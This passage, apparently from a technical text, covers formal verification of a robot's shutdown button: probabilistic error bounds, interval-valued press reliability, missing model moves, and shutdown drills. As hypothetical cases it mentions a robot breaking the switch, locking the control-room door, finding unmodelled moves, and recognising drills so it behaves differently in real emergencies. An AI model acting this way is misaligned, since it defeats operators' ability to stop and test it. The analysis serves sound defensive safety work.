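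A time limit bounds the effect of such errors. If the model misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, its estimate for any event within k steps is wrong by at most kε. Without a limit, a tiny error can reverse the answer. Suppose the model omits a one-in-10,000 chance per step that the robot's arm permanently breaks the switch. Over 10 steps, this changes any probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, but over 10,000 steps the switch breaks with probability 63%. AG EF off then holds in the model even though it is false for the robot.

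Engineers who know a probability only roughly can check the formula for a whole range of values by treating the environment as an opponent that may pick any value in the range at each step. Gerlach and colleagues apply this to an old method for getting a fair result from a biased coin, which is to flip twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. The method is fair if the bias never changes. Using their program, they find that if the bias can vary between 0.59 and 0.61, the two results may not be equally likely, but their probabilities differ by at most 0.1. For the shutdown button, suppose each press works with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. In the worst case, two presses stop the robot with probability 0.978 and three with probability 0.997, so a requirement that the robot stop with probability at least 0.99 must allow three presses.

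A range doesn't help if the model lacks a move altogether, such as locking the control-room door. AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off has a practical advantage over AG EF off here, because it remains true if the real robot has fewer moves than the modelled one. A modeller who is unsure whether the robot can do something should therefore assume that it can. If the formula is true under that assumption, it is also true if the robot can't. AG EF off has no such safe assumption, since an extra robot move may create a route to Off that doesn't really exist. The human's strategy, however, should use only moves that somebody has tried. Even so, a capable robot may find moves that no modeller has thought of.

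The definition of "off" in a formal model can also be wrong. In the robot-and-switch model, off is permanent, but Biyani and colleagues point out that an AI model's decision to stop doesn't show that its process will stay off. Published error bounds don't necessarily cover mistakes about the world either. Nayebi uses "model error" to mean error in the agent's learned objectives, and the proof takes as given how the world responds to the agent's actions.

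Operators can find some of these mistakes by occasionally pressing the real button as a drill. This tests the wiring, the door and the robot together, without relying on a model of them. But a robot that can recognise a drill may behave differently in a real emergency, and drills can't safely cover situations where stopping the robot would do harm.
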